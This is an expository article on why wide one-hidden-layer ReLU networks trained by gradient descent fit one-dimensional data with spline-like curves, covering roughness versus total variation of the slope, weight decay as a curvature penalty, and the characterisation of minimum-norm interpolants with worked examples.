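# Why wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent fit data with smooth, spline-like curves

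## What does it mean to say that a network picks the smoothest curve through the data?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, most of them weights. Training changes the parameters until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. In the simplest regression problem, each example is a point in the plane, with an input x and a desired output y, and the trained network is a curve that passes through or close to the points. Networks usually have far more parameters than there are examples, so they can produce many curves that pass through every point, including some that swing wildly in between. Training usually produces a curve without these wild swings. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, it often resembles a spline, a curve made of simple pieces (straight lines or cubic polynomials) joined end to end.

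The common explanation that training prefers smooth curves is too vague to test, because, as *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) points out, what counts as smooth varies from one account to another. Most work on these networks uses one of two measures of smoothness, and the smoothest curve through a given set of points depends on which measure is used.

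### The network as a bent line

The network takes one number x, passes it to H hidden units, and adds up the results:

f(x) = b₀ + Σ vᵢ (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊, with i running from 1 to H.

Here (z)₊, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of width H has H hidden units, each with an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight v. With one overall bias b₀, the network has 3H + 1 parameters.

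A single unit adds a ramp to the network's output. The ramp is zero on one side of the input β = −b/w, called the unit's breakpoint or knot, and a straight line of slope vw on the other. The sloped part lies to the right of the breakpoint if w is positive and to the left if w is negative. In both cases, the slope of the whole network changes by v|w| as x passes β from left to right. This amount is called the unit's slope change.

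Adding ramps gives a continuous curve that is straight between breakpoints, with at most H + 1 pieces. So a list of breakpoints, slope changes and directions, together with b₀, describes the curve completely. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines*, built their whole analysis on this rewriting. Its advantage is that it removes a redundancy. Double a unit's w and b and halve its v, and the ramp stays exactly where it was, with the same breakpoint and the same slope change. (The redundancy is harmless to the curve but not to training. How a unit's size is split between w and v affects how fast its breakpoint moves, and a good deal turns on that later.)

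In this description the second derivative f″, the rate at which the slope changes, is zero everywhere except at the breakpoints. At each breakpoint it has an infinitely thin spike, a Dirac delta, whose area equals the change in slope there.

### Why the loss does not settle which curve comes out

Training needs a measure of error. The squared loss on data points (xⱼ, yⱼ) is

L = ½ Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

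Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce L. At each step, it computes the gradient of L, which measures how L responds to a small change in each parameter, and subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters, where η is the step size. Once the curve passes exactly through every data point, L and its gradient are both zero, so the parameters stop changing. Such a curve is called an interpolant.

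A network with 200 hidden units has 601 parameters, far more than it needs to fit four or five data points, so it is heavily overparameterised. Sahs and colleagues prove that whenever the breakpoints separate the data, so that no straight piece contains more than one data point, infinitely many choices of breakpoints and slope changes bring the loss to zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four things that could determine which interpolant results from training: the algorithm, the starting parameters, the way the parameters enter the function, and the path that training follows. The resulting preference among solutions is called the implicit bias of training, though many authors call it "implicit regularisation". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that "bias" is the better word, because regularisation ordinarily means giving up some fit in exchange for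 simplicity, whereas an interpolant fits the data exactly.

An example with two weights shows how such a preference can arise without anyone building it in. Suppose a model outputs w₁ + w₂ and the single training example has the target output 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−50, 52) all fit perfectly. But the loss always has the same derivative with respect to both weights, so gradient descent from (0, 0) raises them together and stops at (1, 1). This pair has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. In the lecture *Implicit Biases*, Montúfar (2024) gives the general result that, for models linear in their weights, if gradient descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point.

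That result doesn't transfer directly to a ReLU network, because the network is not linear in its hidden weights. Even where it is nearly linear, "closest to the starting weights" is a condition on the weights, with no obvious meaning for the shape of the curve. Curvature enters when we translate that condition into one on the curve.

### Two ways to add up curvature

Both standard penalties start from the second derivative and total it over all inputs. The roughness of a curve is

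∫ f″(x)² dx,

and the total variation of its slope is

∫ |f″(x)| dx.

The second measure is easier to picture. It adds up every change in slope along the curve, counting both increases and decreases as positive. For a piecewise linear curve, it is the sum of the absolute slope changes at the corners.

Suppose a curve's slope rises from 0 to 1 at a steady rate over a stretch of width ε. Within the stretch f″ equals 1/ε, so the total variation of the slope is (1/ε) × ε = 1 for any ε, while the roughness is (1/ε)² × ε = 1/ε. The turn has roughness 0.1 if its width is 10, and roughness 10 if its width is 0.1. Minimizing roughness therefore favours bending a little everywhere over bending sharply in a few places, while minimizing total variation favours neither. Roughness also grows faster with oscillation. By the calculation in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning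 Dynamics*, a wave of frequency ω has roughness proportional to ω⁴, so doubling the frequency multiplies the roughness by 16 but the total variation of the slope by only 4.

Different penalties give different splines. By Holladay's theorem, the interpolant with the least roughness is the natural cubic spline. It is a cubic polynomial between neighbouring data points, and the pieces agree in value, slope and second derivative where they meet. Beyond the first and last points it continues as a straight line, which is why it is called "natural", as *variational approach to splines* explains.

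The proof is short. Let s be the natural cubic spline, let g be any other interpolant with finite roughness, and let d = g − s, which is zero at every data point. Integrating by parts turns ∫ s″d″ into −∫ s‴d′, because s″ vanishes at the two ends. On each piece s‴ is constant, and d′ integrates to zero between neighbouring data points because d is zero at both. So the cross term disappears, and

∫ g″² = ∫ s″² + ∫ d″².

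The roughness of g exceeds that of s unless d is a straight line, and a straight line that is zero at two or more points is zero everywhere. The natural cubic spline s is therefore the only minimiser. The University of Leeds' *Optimality of Natural Splines* states the result for all interpolants with a square-integrable second derivative. This excludes curves with corners, which could not be minimisers because their roughness is infinite.

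Total variation of the slope goes with the linear spline, which joins neighbouring data points by straight lines. Here uniqueness fails. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, showed that a linear spline always attains the minimum of their penalty but that other curves can attain it too. (Their penalty also takes account of the slopes at the far left and far right. For the symmetric curves below, those two slopes cancel and the penalty reduces to total variation.)

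### Four points and three curves

The data points (−1.5, 2), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 2) outline a valley with a flat floor. The three curves below pass through all four points but differ at x = 0, in the gap between the middle two.

The linear spline has slopes −2, 0 and 2 on its three segments, and the outer segments continue beyond the data. It passes through 0 at x = 0. The slope rises by 2 at x = −0.5 and again at x = 0.5, so its total variation is 2 + 2 = 4. No interpolant has a smaller total variation, because any curve through the points falls by 2 over the first unit of distance and rises by 2 over the last. Its slope must therefore be −2 or lower somewhere in the first unit and 2 or higher somewhere in the last, which requires a total change of at least 4.

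The curve 2|x| − 1 has a single corner at x = 0 instead of a flat floor. It fits the data because it equals 2 at x = ±1.5 and 0 at x = ±0.5. Its slope jumps from −2 to 2 at the corner, so the total variation of the slope is again 4. Its value at x = 0 is −1, which differs by 1 from the value of the curve with the flat floor.

By symmetry, the natural cubic spline has the same second derivative, m, at both inner points. The second derivative of a cubic is a straight line, so f″ equals m from −0.5 to 0.5 and then falls linearly to 0 at ±1.5. The slope at x = 0 is zero, also by symmetry, so the slope at x = 0.5 is m/2. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, the curve rises by m/2 because of that slope and by m/3 because of the bending, for a total of 5m/6. This rise must equal 2 to fit the data, so m = 2.4.

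The rest follows. In the middle the curve is 1.2x² − 0.3, since it must equal 0 at x = 0.5, and its value at x = 0 is −0.3. The total variation is the area under f″, which is 2.4 for the middle stretch and 1.2 for each outer one, or 4.8. The roughness is the area under f″². The middle contributes 2.4² = 5.76 and each outer stretch contributes a third of that, 1.92, for a total of 5.76 + 3.84 = 9.6. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, give a closed form for such splines as a sum of cubed distances to the data points, and in this case it comes to

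f(x) = 0.2|x + 1.5|³ − 0.2|x + 0.5|³ − 0.2|x − 0.5|³ + 0.2|x − 1.5|³ − 1.6,

which a reader can check at all four points.

| Curve | Value at x = 0 | Total variation of the slope | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spline | 0 | 4 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | −0.3 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Single corner at x = 0 | −1 | 4 | infinite |

The cubic spline has the larger total variation because it ends with slopes of ±2.4, where ±2 would have been enough. It starts turning early, so it has to climb more steeply later to reach the data.

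### Roughness when every bend is a corner

The infinite entries are a problem for the whole idea. A corner is the limit of a turn made over a stretch of width ε, as ε shrinks to zero. If the slope changes by c, the roughness of the turn is c²/ε, which grows without bound as ε shrinks. A ReLU network of finite width bends only at corners, so its roughness is infinite unless it is a single straight line. Taken literally, then, "training minimises roughness" would not distinguish between the candidates.

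Sahs and colleagues get round this by measuring a network's roughness as the sum of its squared slope changes, one term per unit. They write this sum as if it were equal to the integral, but the two are not equal, and the sum is better treated as a definition of roughness. The definition is justified by how the sum behaves when the network has many units. Suppose the breakpoints are evenly spaced a distance h apart and the network follows a smooth curve g. The unit with its breakpoint at β must then change the slope by about g″(β) × h, which is how much the slope of g changes between one breakpoint and the next. Squaring these changes and adding them gives approximately h × ∫ g″². At a fixed spacing, the sum is therefore the true roughness of the smooth curve times a constant, so it ranks smooth curves in the same order. If the breakpoints are unevenly spaced, bending counts for less where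 they are dense, because the slope change is divided among more units.

Suppose the four-point example has 300 breakpoints, spaced 0.01 apart between −1.5 and 1.5. A network that follows the natural cubic spline then has a sum of squared slope changes of about 0.01 × 9.6 = 0.096. For the linear spline, one unit at each corner must supply the whole slope change of 2, so the sum is 2² + 2² = 8, more than eighty times as large. With these breakpoints, the substitute therefore favours the cubic spline.

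The ranking changes if the breakpoints can move. If 150 of the 300 are at x = −0.5 and the other 150 are at x = 0.5, each unit needs a slope change of only 2/150, and the sum of squares for the linear spline drops to 300 × (2/150)², or about 0.053. This is less than the evenly spread network needed for the cubic spline. Moving the cubic spline's breakpoints can't bring its sum down that far, because with H units the sum is at least the square of the total variation, divided by H. For the cubic spline, this minimum is 4.8²/300, or about 0.077. So when the breakpoints can go anywhere, a small sum of squared slope changes means a small total variation, which favours the linear spline. This arithmetic doesn't prove that gradient descent minimises the sum in either case, but it shows that the meaning of "the smoothest curve" for a network depends on whether its breakpoints move.

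### The strong claim and the qualified one

Several groups arrived at versions of the claim between 2018 and 2020. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) explained why small initial weights lead to simple piecewise linear curves. A year later, Savarese and colleagues connected the size of the weights to the total variation of the slope. The cubic spline result came from four groups: Williams, Trager and colleagues in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019); Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte in *How Implicit Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2019); Jin and Montúfar; and Sahs and colleagues in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), a preprint that already contained the finite-width definition of roughness.

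The strong form of the claim is that gradient descent on a wide ReLU network always returns the interpolant with the least roughness. For the four points above, the value at x = 0 would then be −0.3 (or very near it, at finite width) no matter how training starts. Brief summaries can give this impression, such as the line in Montúfar's lecture that training is "biased towards functions with low curvature", but Montúfar immediately adds that the initialisation determines the penalty.

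Early experiments contradicted the strong form of the claim, that training always selects the curve of least roughness. Maennel and colleagues trained networks with, for example, 200 hidden units on five points, with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. They usually got the linear spline, but the same network with larger initial weights produced a different curve through the same points. The curve of least roughness depends only on the data, so if training always selected it, changing the initial weights would not change the result.

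The roughness penalty depends on how the network is trained. Williams and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the lazy, or kernel, regime, the hidden weights barely move and the breakpoints stay close to their initial positions. Training then minimises a weighted measure of roughness, and with a suitable uniform initialisation the result is a cubic spline. In the adaptive regime, the breakpoints move and gather at some of the data points, which pulls the curve towards a linear spline. Ordinary training can fall anywhere between these extremes.

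This claim has stronger support in the lazy regime than in the adaptive regime. For the lazy regime, theorems identify the penalty and the curve in the limit of large width. For the adaptive regime, Williams and colleagues analyse where the breakpoints tend to go and back the analysis with experiments. Their work suggests a tendency towards linear splines but does not prove that training minimises total variation. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that there is still no general guarantee that training reaches the interpolant with the smallest total variation norm, the many-input counterpart of the penalty defined here.

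## How does keeping the weights small become a penalty on curvature?

Practitioners often discourage large weights by adding a penalty to the loss. Instead of L alone, training then minimises

L + λC, where C = ½ Σ (vᵢ² + wᵢ²)

and λ is a small positive number. Each step of gradient descent now also shrinks every weight by a small fraction of itself, which is why the method goes by the name of weight decay. C is a sum over individual weights and contains no derivative of the curve. Minimising it nevertheless amounts, almost exactly, to minimising the total variation of the slope.

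*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) argued from experiments that something other than the number of units limits the complexity of what a network learns, and suggested that the limit might be the size of the weights. If so, we can allow unlimited units and ask which curves a network can produce with small weights. Savarese and colleagues answered this question for networks with one input.

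### The representation cost

Many settings of the weights produce the same curve, some with much larger weights than others. The representation cost R(f) of a curve f is the smallest value of C among networks of any width that produce f. Since L depends only on the curve, when a sufficiently wide network minimises L + λC, its curve minimises L + λR(f) over all curves.

A finite network produces only piecewise linear curves, so the penalty for a smooth curve f has to be defined as a limit. Savarese and colleagues took the limit of the smallest penalties for networks that approach f uniformly along the whole line. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) corrected this definition in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*. They required the network to be close to f only on a range that widens as the error shrinks, and to equal f at x = 0. The original definition gives an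 infinite penalty for a curve like log(1 + x²), which keeps rising but ever more slowly. Every finite network is straight beyond its last breakpoint, so none can stay close to this curve along the whole line. The corrected definition gives a penalty of 4.

The theorem of Savarese and colleagues is

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. The first quantity is the total variation of the slope. The other, the boundary term, depends only on the two end slopes.

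### From squared weights to absolute slope changes

The derivation starts from the redundancy in each unit. Rescaling w and b against v leaves the ramp unchanged, but it changes the unit's contribution to C. A unit with w = 4 and v = 1 contributes ½(16 + 1) = 8.5, while the same ramp with w = 2 and v = 2 contributes only 4. No other split does better, because

½(v² + w²) = |v||w| + ½(|v| − |w|)²,

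and rescaling doesn't alter the product |v||w|. The smallest possible contribution is therefore |v||w|, which the unit reaches when its two weights have equal size.

|v||w| is the absolute value of the unit's slope change, so C equals the sum of the absolute slope changes once each one is split between v and w to minimize the penalty. The squares disappear because a slope change is a product of two weights and the penalty applies to both. If the input weights were fixed at ±1 and the penalty applied only to v, C would be half the sum of squared slope changes, which is the finite-width measure of roughness up to a constant. Whether weight size corresponds to total variation or to roughness therefore depends on whether the input weights are also trained and penalized.

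The penalty adds up the absolute values of the units' slope changes, so splitting a change among more units doesn't reduce it. If 150 units at one breakpoint equally share a slope change of 2, the sum of the squared changes is 150 times smaller than with one unit, but the penalty is still 2.

Neyshabur and colleagues had already found this equivalence for networks without unpenalised biases, and Savarese and colleagues checked that it also holds with them. In their review *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, Parhi and Nowak (2023) call the condition |v| = |w| the neural balance theorem. They compare the resulting penalty to the lasso, a statistical method that penalises the absolute values of coefficients and tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

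### Differentiating the network twice

Written as a formula, the second derivative of the whole network, with its spike at each breakpoint, is

f″(x) = Σ vᵢ|wᵢ| δ(x − βᵢ),

where δ is the Dirac delta. With infinitely many units the spikes can merge into a smooth density. The value of f″ at x is then the slope change, per unit of input, that comes from units with breakpoints near x. As long as no two units share a breakpoint, ∫ |f″| equals the sum of the absolute slope changes, and the theorem looks finished.

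The weight penalty can exceed the integral of |f″| because the slope changes of units that share a breakpoint can cancel. A network without a separate linear term has to build the line y = x out of ramps, such as (x)₊ − (−x)₊. One unit changes the slope at zero by +1 and the other by −1, so the second derivative is zero everywhere, but the weight penalty is 2. The boundary term accounts for this penalty because the slope is 1 at both the far left and the far right, which gives |1 + 1| = 2.

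### The direction each unit faces

In the general case, let r(x) be the density of slope change from units whose ramps lie to the right of their breakpoints, and l(x) the density from units whose ramps lie to the left. Then f″ = r + l, and the cost is ∫ (|r| + |l|). The curve determines r + l but not r − l.

That freedom is small. Turning a unit round at its breakpoint preserves its slope change and alters the curve only by a straight line, because (x − β)₊ − (β − x)₊ = x − β. The free output bias b₀ can correct the height of the line at no cost, so only its slope matters. At the far left only left-facing units are active, and the slope there is −∫ l. At the far right it is ∫ r. Adding the two gives

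∫ (r − l) dx = f′(−∞) + f′(+∞).

The remaining problem is to find the cheapest r − l with this total. Savarese and colleagues solve it with a Lagrange multiplier, but there is a shorter way. For any two numbers, |r| + |l| is the larger of |r + l| and |r − l|, so the cost is

∫ max( |f″|, |r − l| ) dx.

This cost can't be less than ∫ |f″| or the boundary term, |∫ (r − l)|. The larger of these two bounds is attainable. If ∫ |f″| is larger, we can distribute r − l in proportion to |f″|, so that it never exceeds |f″| in size, and the cost is exactly ∫ |f″|. If the boundary term is larger, we can give r − l the same sign everywhere and make it at least as large as |f″| in size, and the cost is exactly the boundary term.

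In many problems the boundary term has no effect. Savarese and colleagues show that this term is at most ∫ |f″| + 2|f′(x)| for every x, so the penalty is exactly ∫ |f″| if the curve is level at any point or its slope changes sign at a corner. Every curve through the four points of the valley example falls and later rises, so its penalty is ∫ |f″|. This is 4.8 for the natural cubic spline and 4 for both the linear spline and the single-corner curve, so the cubic spline is not an interpolant with the smallest weights.

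The boundary term does matter for curves that rise or fall throughout. Take several points on the line y = 3x. The line has a penalty of |3 + 3| = 6. A curve that follows the line through all the data but is flat to the left of the first point needs only one ramp of slope 3, so its penalty is 3. So even when the data lie exactly on a line, the smallest weights don't produce that line. The two curves differ only outside the range of the data, where the loss doesn't constrain the fit.

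### Adding a free straight line

Ongie and colleagues remove the complication by giving the network an extra term ax and leaving a out of the penalty. The direction of each unit then no longer matters, because the extra term can absorb any straight line, and the cost becomes

R₁(f) = ∫ |f″(x)| dx.

Such a term is called a skip connection because it carries the input directly to the output, bypassing the hidden units. It removes the penalty on straight lines but makes no new curves available, because two ReLU units can already build any straight line. For the points on y = 3x, the line is now the only interpolant with zero penalty. Ongie and colleagues also use a skip connection in their version for several inputs, where the correction for the linear part would be more complicated.

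### Why the penalty leaves out the hidden biases

C contains no biases, and Savarese and colleagues note that penalising the hidden ones would substantially change the result. The breakpoint of a unit is at −b/w, so a unit with a distant breakpoint needs a bias that is large compared with its input weight. If b² is included in the penalty, the rescaling argument still works, but the cheapest contribution of a unit becomes

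|v|√(w² + b²) = |v||w|√(1 + β²).

*Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) proves the corresponding formula for curves. When a straight line can be added without penalty, the penalty on a curve f is ∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx. A slope change at x = 0 adds its own size to the penalty, and the same change at x = 3 adds more than three times as much.

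For the four valley points, this breaks the tie between the linear spline and the single-corner curve. The linear spline has slope changes of 2 at x = ±0.5, so its penalty is now 4 × √1.25, or about 4.47. The single-corner curve still has a penalty of 4, because its corner is at zero. It is the only minimiser, since every interpolant needs a total slope change of at least 4, and a slope change anywhere but zero adds more than its own size to the penalty. If all four points move 10 units to the right, the same shape has a penalty of about 40. The penalty now depends on where the origin is, which has nothing to do with curvature.

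Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the penalty includes the biases, the minimiser is unique and, under a condition on the data, has the fewest corners any interpolant can have. They also trained networks of 200 units, without a skip connection, using a penalty of λ = 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the trained curve had two corners, the fewest that could fit the data. When it excluded them, the breakpoints were scattered, one bend was nearly smooth, and the curve had an extra corner at x = 0. In this toy example, a choice many practitioners regard as minor visibly changed the curve.

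### A linear spline always attains the minimum

With the biases free again, the formula can be used to find an interpolant with the smallest weights. Between two neighbouring data points, the average slope of any interpolant equals the slope of the straight segment joining them, so the interpolant's slope must somewhere equal that value or jump past it at a corner. From left to right, the slope passes through the slopes of all the segments in order, so in total it must change by at least the sum of the absolute differences between successive segment slopes. A linear spline through the data changes slope by exactly that sum.

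We can take any interpolant, keep its two end slopes, and replace everything between the first and last data points with straight segments. This leaves the boundary term unchanged and doesn't increase the total variation. A linear spline with suitably chosen end slopes therefore always attains the minimum, as Savarese and colleagues showed.

A similar argument covers training that doesn't fit the data exactly. When λ is above zero, the best curve usually misses the points slightly because doing so lowers C. If we take any minimiser of L + λC and join its values at the data inputs with straight lines, the loss stays the same and C can't rise. So for any loss function that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a piecewise linear minimiser with breakpoints only at data inputs.

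This limits how many units the network needs. Savarese and colleagues show that N + 1 units are enough for N data points when the network has no skip connection. With a skip connection, N − 2 are enough, because the linear spline can continue straight beyond the first and last points, with corners only at the points in between. Infinite width is therefore a convenience in the proof. A network with somewhat more units than data points can reach the minimum, and making it wider doesn't lower that minimum.

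### Ten points, two networks

To check the theory, Savarese and colleagues trained one network with 20 units and another with 100 on the same ten data points. They minimised the squared loss plus a weight penalty with coefficient λ = 0.00001, small enough for both networks to fit the points almost perfectly. The smallest possible weight penalty for an exact fit is 4.35, before multiplying by λ.

For both networks, half the sum of the squared weights was as small as the theorem allows, and so was the penalty on the curves they produced. The curves still differed. In one stretch, for example, one curve changed slope gradually where the other did so abruptly, which leaves the total variation of the slope the same as long as the slope keeps changing in the same direction.

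Both networks reached the minimum, which was not guaranteed. R(f) is convex in the curve, so it has no poor local minima, but L + λC is not convex in the weights, so training could have stopped somewhere worse. However, the experiment used only one set of points, and the penalty was present throughout. With λ = 0.00001, the penalty has little effect on the fit, but it still determines which interpolant has the lowest total, because the loss is practically zero for all of them.

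### The spline problem behind the network

Parhi and Nowak (2019), in *The Role of Neural Network Activation Functions*, reached the same penalty from the other direction, starting with curves instead of weights. They consider the space of all functions whose slope has bounded variation, which means that ∫ |f″| is finite. The space contains curves with corners as well as many smooth ones. It excludes y = x², whose slope changes without limit along the line, and any function with a jump. The problem is to find the function in this space that minimises

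L + λ ∫ |f″(x)| dx.

This is a spline problem over an infinite-dimensional space of functions, with no network in it. Spline theory has a representer theorem, which guarantees that such a problem has a solution with a simple finite form, in this case a linear spline with at most N − 2 knots. Parhi and Nowak add that a ReLU network with a skip connection is itself a linear spline, and that its weight decay penalty equals ∫ |f″| once its weights are balanced. A network with at least N − 2 units that reaches the global minimum of its penalised loss has therefore solved the problem over the whole space, including functions the network cannot represent.

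Their 2023 review describes the whole set of solutions in the same terms. The average of any two solutions is also a solution, and the solutions that are not averages of others are networks with fewer units than data points.

This approach also explains that the ReLU is special because its second derivative is a single spike. For some other activation functions, a different derivative is a single spike. If each unit computes the cube of (wx + b)₊ and the penalty is ½ Σ (vᵢ² + wᵢ⁶), the network solves the corresponding problem for the integral of the absolute fourth derivative, and splines with cubic pieces solve it. These are generally not natural cubic splines, which minimise roughness. Weight decay does not similarly make a ReLU network fit a cubic spline.

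### What happens without the penalty

The theorem describes global minima of a loss with an explicit penalty. It does not show that gradient descent on L alone minimises the total variation of the slope, or even that it minimises C.

Even with the penalty, training may not reach the global minimum. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, study classification, where the curve has to be at least 1 at some inputs and at most −1 at others. For four inputs with alternating labels, the smallest possible penalty is 6. Without a skip connection, which adds an unpenalised straight line to the curve, they find stationary points with penalties of 7 and 11, where no small adjustment of the weights gives a first-order improvement. With a skip connection, every stationary point is a global minimum. When they trained networks with the Adam optimiser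 and a small weight penalty, those with a skip connection consistently came close to the minimum. Without one, the best runs reached the minimum, but the average run typically stayed well above it. Their proofs cover only classification, so they suggest that regression could have the same problem but don't establish it.

This argument depends on the penalty. The earlier unit with w = 4 and v = 1 produces the same ramp as one with w = v = 2, but its penalty is more than twice as large. The loss L is constant along the path of rescalings between the two, so its gradient has no component in that direction, and only the penalty pushes the weights towards balance. Training on L alone also stops at a perfect fit, even if smaller weights would fit equally well.

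When a model is linear in its weights, gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, because it converges to the solution closest to its starting point. This argument doesn't carry over directly to a ReLU network, which can't start with all its hidden parameters and output weights at zero because their gradients would also be zero and they would never move.

In a 2019 experiment, Parhi and Nowak used the optimiser AdaGrad to train networks of 200 ReLU units with and without a penalty of λ = 0.00001. The penalised network didn't reproduce the linear spline, but its curve had the same total variation, as the theory predicts. The unpenalised network had extra bumps between the first and second data points and between the second and third, so it did not minimise the total variation. One data set and one optimiser can't establish what gradient descent does in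 general, but the comparison shows that the penalty is not always redundant.

If unpenalised training does favour small weights in some circumstances, it may also favour small biases. Boursier and Flammarion expect this because gradient updates treat biases and weights alike. The matching penalty on the curve would then be the one weighted by √(1 + x²). In their experiments, networks with small initial weights ended up with few corners whether or not the explicit penalty included the biases, as one would expect if training itself had kept the biases small.

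## Which interpolants have the smallest weights, and why is there more than one?

In the valley example, the linear spline and 2|x| − 1 both have the smallest possible penalty, as do infinitely many other curves. Interpolants with the smallest penalty the data allow are called minimum-norm interpolants. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives a rule that describes all of them for any data set. Hanin's networks have a skip connection and unpenalised biases, so the penalty on the curve is ∫ |f″|.

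### Reading the curvature off the data

The rule needs only the slopes of the segments that join neighbouring data points. If the slope increases at a data point, the data bend upwards there and the point gets the sign +. If the slope decreases, the sign is −, and if it stays the same, the sign is zero. The first and last points have no sign, because each has a segment on only one side. An interpolant has the minimum norm exactly when it meets these conditions:

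- Up to the second data point, and from the second-to-last one onwards, it follows the linear spline, including beyond the data.
- Between neighbouring points with different signs, and on both sides of a point with sign zero, it is straight.
- Along a run of neighbouring points with the same sign, it is convex if the sign is + and concave if it is −. It stays between the linear spline and the extensions of the segments just before and just after the run.

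Minimum-norm interpolants can differ only where consecutive points have the same sign. In *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020) had already proved an equivalent description that covers smooth curves as well as piecewise linear ones. They also showed that the minimum-norm interpolant is unique if and only if no two neighbouring points are both + or both −. It is therefore always unique with three data points. When it is not unique, there are uncountably many minimum-norm interpolants.

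In the valley example, the segments have slopes −2, 0 and 2, so both inner points have the sign +. Every minimum-norm interpolant follows the line of slope −2 up to x = −0.5 and the line of slope 2 from x = 0.5. In between, it can be any convex curve that joins the two lines and doesn't go below 2|x| − 1. One such curve is the parabola 2x² − 0.5. Its slope matches that of each line where they meet, so the whole interpolant has no corners. Its penalty is still 4 because its slope rises from −2 to 2 without decreasing. At x = 0, a minimum-norm interpolant can take any value from −1 to 0.

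An interpolant with the smallest weights need not follow straight lines between the points, but for some data sets it must. Maennel and colleagues used five points with outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The slope changes at the three interior points have signs +, −, +, and the linear spline is the only minimum-norm interpolant. When a network returns the linear spline on those points, we can't tell whether training favours small weights or favours straight lines for some other reason. The valley points can distinguish these two explanations.

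### Why the extra bending is free

Debarre and colleagues prove their result with an auxiliary function η, called a dual certificate. For the valley points, η is zero up to x = −1.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = −0.5, stays at 1 until x = 0.5, and falls back to zero at x = 1.5. Since η never exceeds 1 in size, ∫ |f″| is at least ∫ ηf″. Integrating by parts twice moves both derivatives onto η, whose second derivative is zero except at its four corners. These corners are at the data points, so

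∫ ηf″ dx = f(−1.5) − f(−0.5) − f(0.5) + f(1.5) = 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4.

All interpolants share these four values, so none has a penalty below 4. The penalty equals 4 only if the curve never bends downwards and bends only between −0.5 and 0.5, where η is 1. How the curve distributes its bending within that gap doesn't affect the penalty.

For other data, η equals the sign of each inner data point, is zero at the first and last points, and is linear between neighboring points. It stays at 1 or −1 across a whole gap only if the signs at both ends agree. Hanin's rule follows from this.

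The argument also shows why the natural cubic spline, whose penalty is 4.8, is not a minimum-norm interpolant. It bends between 0.5 and 1.5, where η is less than 1, and its value at x = 1 is 0.85, while every minimum-norm interpolant has the value 1 there. Only in the middle gap does it have the form of a minimum-norm interpolant, since 1.2x² − 0.3 is convex and lies between the linear spline and 2|x| − 1.

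How far apart can the tied curves be? In each gap with equal signs at both ends, they fill a triangle. One side is the segment between the two data points, and the opposite vertex is where the extended neighbouring segments meet. If the gap has width h and the linear spline changes slope by a and b at its two ends, a short calculation puts that vertex at a vertical distance of

h × |a||b| / (|a| + |b|)

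from the segment. For the valley points this is 1 × 4/4 = 1. If the data come from a smooth function g at a small spacing h, both slope changes are about h × g″, and the distance is only about h²|g″|/2. The ambiguity therefore shrinks quickly as smooth data become denser. With noisy data the slopes can change sharply from one segment to the next, and the triangles can be tall.

Allowing a small error in the fit doesn't break the tie. Debarre and colleagues prove that, for a strictly convex loss such as the squared loss, all minimisers of L + λ∫ |f″| take the same values at the data inputs, so they are the minimum-norm interpolants of slightly shifted data. For the valley, a small λ lowers the fitted values at the outer points from 2 to 2 − λ and raises those at the inner points from 0 to λ. Both signs remain +, so the family of convex curves is still tied.

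In classification, a small penalty does narrow the choice of minimum-norm classifier. Drabik and colleagues found that, with the logistic loss and unpenalised biases, it forces all the corners within a run of equally labelled points to fall between two particular neighbouring inputs. Most minimum-norm classifiers are therefore not limits of penalised training as λ goes to zero.

### The fewest corners

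One way to choose among tied curves is to count corners, since each corner needs at least one hidden unit. Suppose the linear spline has slope changes a and b of the same sign at the two ends of a gap. Debarre and colleagues replace these two corners with one corner of size a + b, where the neighbouring segments meet when extended. The penalty stays the same, and so does the curve outside the gap. For the valley points, this turns the linear spline into 2|x| − 1.

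Merging corners in this way leaves k/2 corners, rounded up, for a run of k equal signs. No interpolant can have fewer. If three neighbouring data points are not in a line, every curve through them has to bend in the direction of the middle point's sign somewhere between the outer two, and a run of k equal signs contains k/2 such stretches, rounded up, that do not overlap. So at least one minimum-norm interpolant has the fewest corners of all interpolants. Debarre and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one in at most two passes through the data.

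If a run has an odd length of three or more, infinitely many minimum-norm interpolants share the lowest number of corners. One example is the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on the parabola y = x². The segments between them have slopes −3, −1, 1 and 3, so all three inner points have the sign +, and two corners are enough. The outer pieces must have slopes −3 and 3, but the middle piece can pass through (0, 0) with any slope u from −1 to 1. The slope changes are 3 + u and 3 − u, which add up to a penalty of 6 for every u.

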